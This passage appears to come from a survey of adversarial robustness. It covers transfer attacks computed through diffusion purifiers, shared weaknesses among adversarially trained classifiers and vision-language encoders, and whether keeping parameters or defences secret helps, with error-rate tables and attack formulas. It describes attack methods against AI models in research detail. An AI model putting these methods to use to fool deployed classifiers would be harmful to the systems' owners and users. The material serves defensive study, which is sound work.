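An attacker can also include a purifier in the surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, did this with a fast diffusion purifier called DDIM. Because the purifier is random, each step of their attack averages the loss over K = 5 runs:

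J(x̃) = (1/K) · Σₖ L(f(g(x̃; ωₖ)), y)

Here ωₖ is the random choices in run k. The attacker runs ordinary PGD on this average, which favours changes that survive purification. The table shows error rates for some of the purifiers at a budget of only 4/255.

| Target's purifier | Accuracy without an attack | Errors, attack computed on the classifier alone | Errors, attack computed through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
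| None | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 87.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 89.4% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 95.4% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 97.8% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Accuracy on unattacked images without a purifier is 100% because the test used only images the classifier got right. DiffPure and ContrastDiff work almost perfectly against an attacker who ignores the purifier, since most of their errors also occur without an attack. But they fail more than half the time against an attacker who expects some purifier and trains on a different one.

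Wang, Zheng and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 80.4%, or 79.5% across the eight purifiers when the unpurified classifier is excluded. But the surrogate and the target use the same classifier, a public ResNet-50, so the attacker has full access to half of the system. The researchers chose this design to isolate the purifier's effect. The results show that hiding only the purifier gives little protection, but they don't measure how often the attack would work for someone who also has to train the classifier.

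The success of a transferred attack depends heavily on the purifier used in the surrogate. Against DiffPure, an attack computed through a mean filter caused errors on only 7.4% of images, compared with 63.6% for one computed through DDIM. A strong purifier removes most changes, so those that survive it are likely to survive a weaker one too, but not vice versa.

### Do similar defences share weaknesses?

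Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue more broadly that an attacker who breaks one defence may have broken every defence built for the same purpose. Such defences train models to ignore similar parts of an image, and the models remain sensitive to similar parts too. To measure this, they marked each entry of a model's input gradient as positive, negative or too small to matter, and compared the maps between models. The maps of adversarially trained classifiers resembled each other even across architectures, while those of ordinary classifiers barely did.

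The attacks were much weaker against classifiers than against purifiers. PGD examples made at 4/255 on one of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers fooled another of the four 5.8% of the time on average, and at most 13.6% of the time. White-box PGD fooled the same classifiers on 14.2% to 42.0% of the images. Every classifier in the comparison had labelled all of these images correctly before the attack.

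PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary classifiers on an average of 2.8% of the images, while those made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled three other adversarially trained classifiers on 4.5%. This fits the idea that adversarially trained classifiers may share more of their few remaining weaknesses. But they were safer against the better attack, OPS, which was designed for transfer. It fooled them on 4.3% of the images and the ordinary classifiers on 14.3%.

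The clearest case of trained defences sharing weaknesses comes from vision-language models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed only the image encoder. Pictures altered to fool one robust encoder, FARE, caused errors on 11.6% of questions when the target used another, SimCLIP. A white-box attack on the SimCLIP system succeeded only slightly more often, at 12.8%. Pictures altered using an ordinary encoder rarely fooled the robust ones, with success rates of 0.6% or less.

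If defences share weaknesses, switching between them at random protects a model less than it seems to, because one adversarial example may work on all of them. Combining defences from different families, such as an adversarially trained classifier behind a purifier, might do better. The study did not test whether adversarial examples transfer between families.

### What secrecy achieves

Hiding a model's parameters is not enough to stop a non-adaptive attack, but publishing them makes an attack easier. The ensemble-trained network's average accuracy fell from 95.3% in the first development round of the competition to 77.3% in the final, after the network had been released. The winning attackers computed their untargeted examples on eight models at once, including this one. The drop is not a clean measure of how much secrecy helps, because the final used different images and the attacks had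 improved by then.

Hiding the architecture seems to help less. Single-step examples made on an ordinary Inception v3 caused a 35.6% error rate in an adversarially trained Inception v3, and those made on an Inception v4 caused 36.3%, so knowing the architecture gave the attacker no advantage. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images. How the owner trained the network mattered far more than its architecture. Knowing the architecture family is more useful between undefended networks, where examples transfer strongly from small to large members of the same family.

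Inkawhich and colleagues' experiments with separate training images suggest that keeping training data secret protects a model mainly when the attacker wants it to output one particular label. Against PDFrate, having the owner's training data gave the attacker little advantage.

#### Hiding whether the model is defended

Fenaux and colleagues study whether an owner should reveal that a model has a defence at all. They treat this as a game in which the owner deploys a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker uses a defended or an ordinary surrogate. The attacker wants the target's error rate to be high and the owner wants it to be low. These are the error rates for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet:

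| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the owner has to announce which model they chose, the attacker will pick the matching surrogate. The owner then does best with a defended model, with an error rate of 36.4%.

If the choice is secret, the owner can keep the attacker guessing. With q as the probability of deploying an undefended model, both surrogates are equally good for the attacker when

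58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.215. The expected error rate is then 36.07%, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Secrecy is therefore worth 0.34 percentage points to the owner.

The researchers repeated this for nine attacks on two datasets. Secrecy helped the owner in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. A real attacker can also choose among the attacks. When the game included that choice, secrecy did not help on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet, or about nine images in 5,000.

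Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but the conflict appears very small in their results. An attacker who thinks the problem through will usually expect a defence anyway, so announcing one reveals little. Such small differences could also change with a different selection of models, because each entry in the table is an average over the models the researchers happened to collect.

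Secrecy helps more against an attacker who guesses wrong about whether the model is defended. With VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, an owner whose attackers never consider a defence would gain nearly 14 points by keeping it secret. The game excludes this case because it assumes that the attacker knows all the error rates and chooses accordingly. It also covers only secrecy about whether a defence exists, so it doesn't measure the harm from publishing the defence's code or the model's parameters.

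### Transferred and white-box attacks

A transferred adversarial example x̃ is only one of the many inputs within the perturbation budget, so

L(x̃, y) ≤ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x′, y)

If x̃ fails, some other input within the budget may still succeed. Finding it may just require the target's own gradient.

A defence can work much better against transferred attacks than against white-box ones. Ensemble adversarial training limited Inception v3's error rate to 34.0% under the worst transferred attack. Under the white-box attack that begins with a random step, Tramèr and colleagues report an error rate similar to the 64.8% of the version with ordinary adversarial training. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, an adversarially trained Swin-B misclassified at most 5.4% of PGD examples from other defended classifiers, but 32.4% of those computed on the model itself.

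An owner who relies on a defence against transferred attacks therefore has to keep the model's parameters secret for as long as the model is in use. If they leak, the earlier tests no longer cover the attacks the model will face.

Even a white-box test covers only the kinds of change that the tester allows. On MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or white, Tramèr and colleagues rounded every pixel to one or the other before classification. White-box I-FGSM with a per-pixel budget of 0.3 then produced an error rate of at most 11.4%. When they rotated the digits by 20 degrees before running the same attack, the error rate rose to 35%, although rotation alone kept it under 5%. Flipping five random pixels as well raised it above 50%, and an adversarially trained model did no better.
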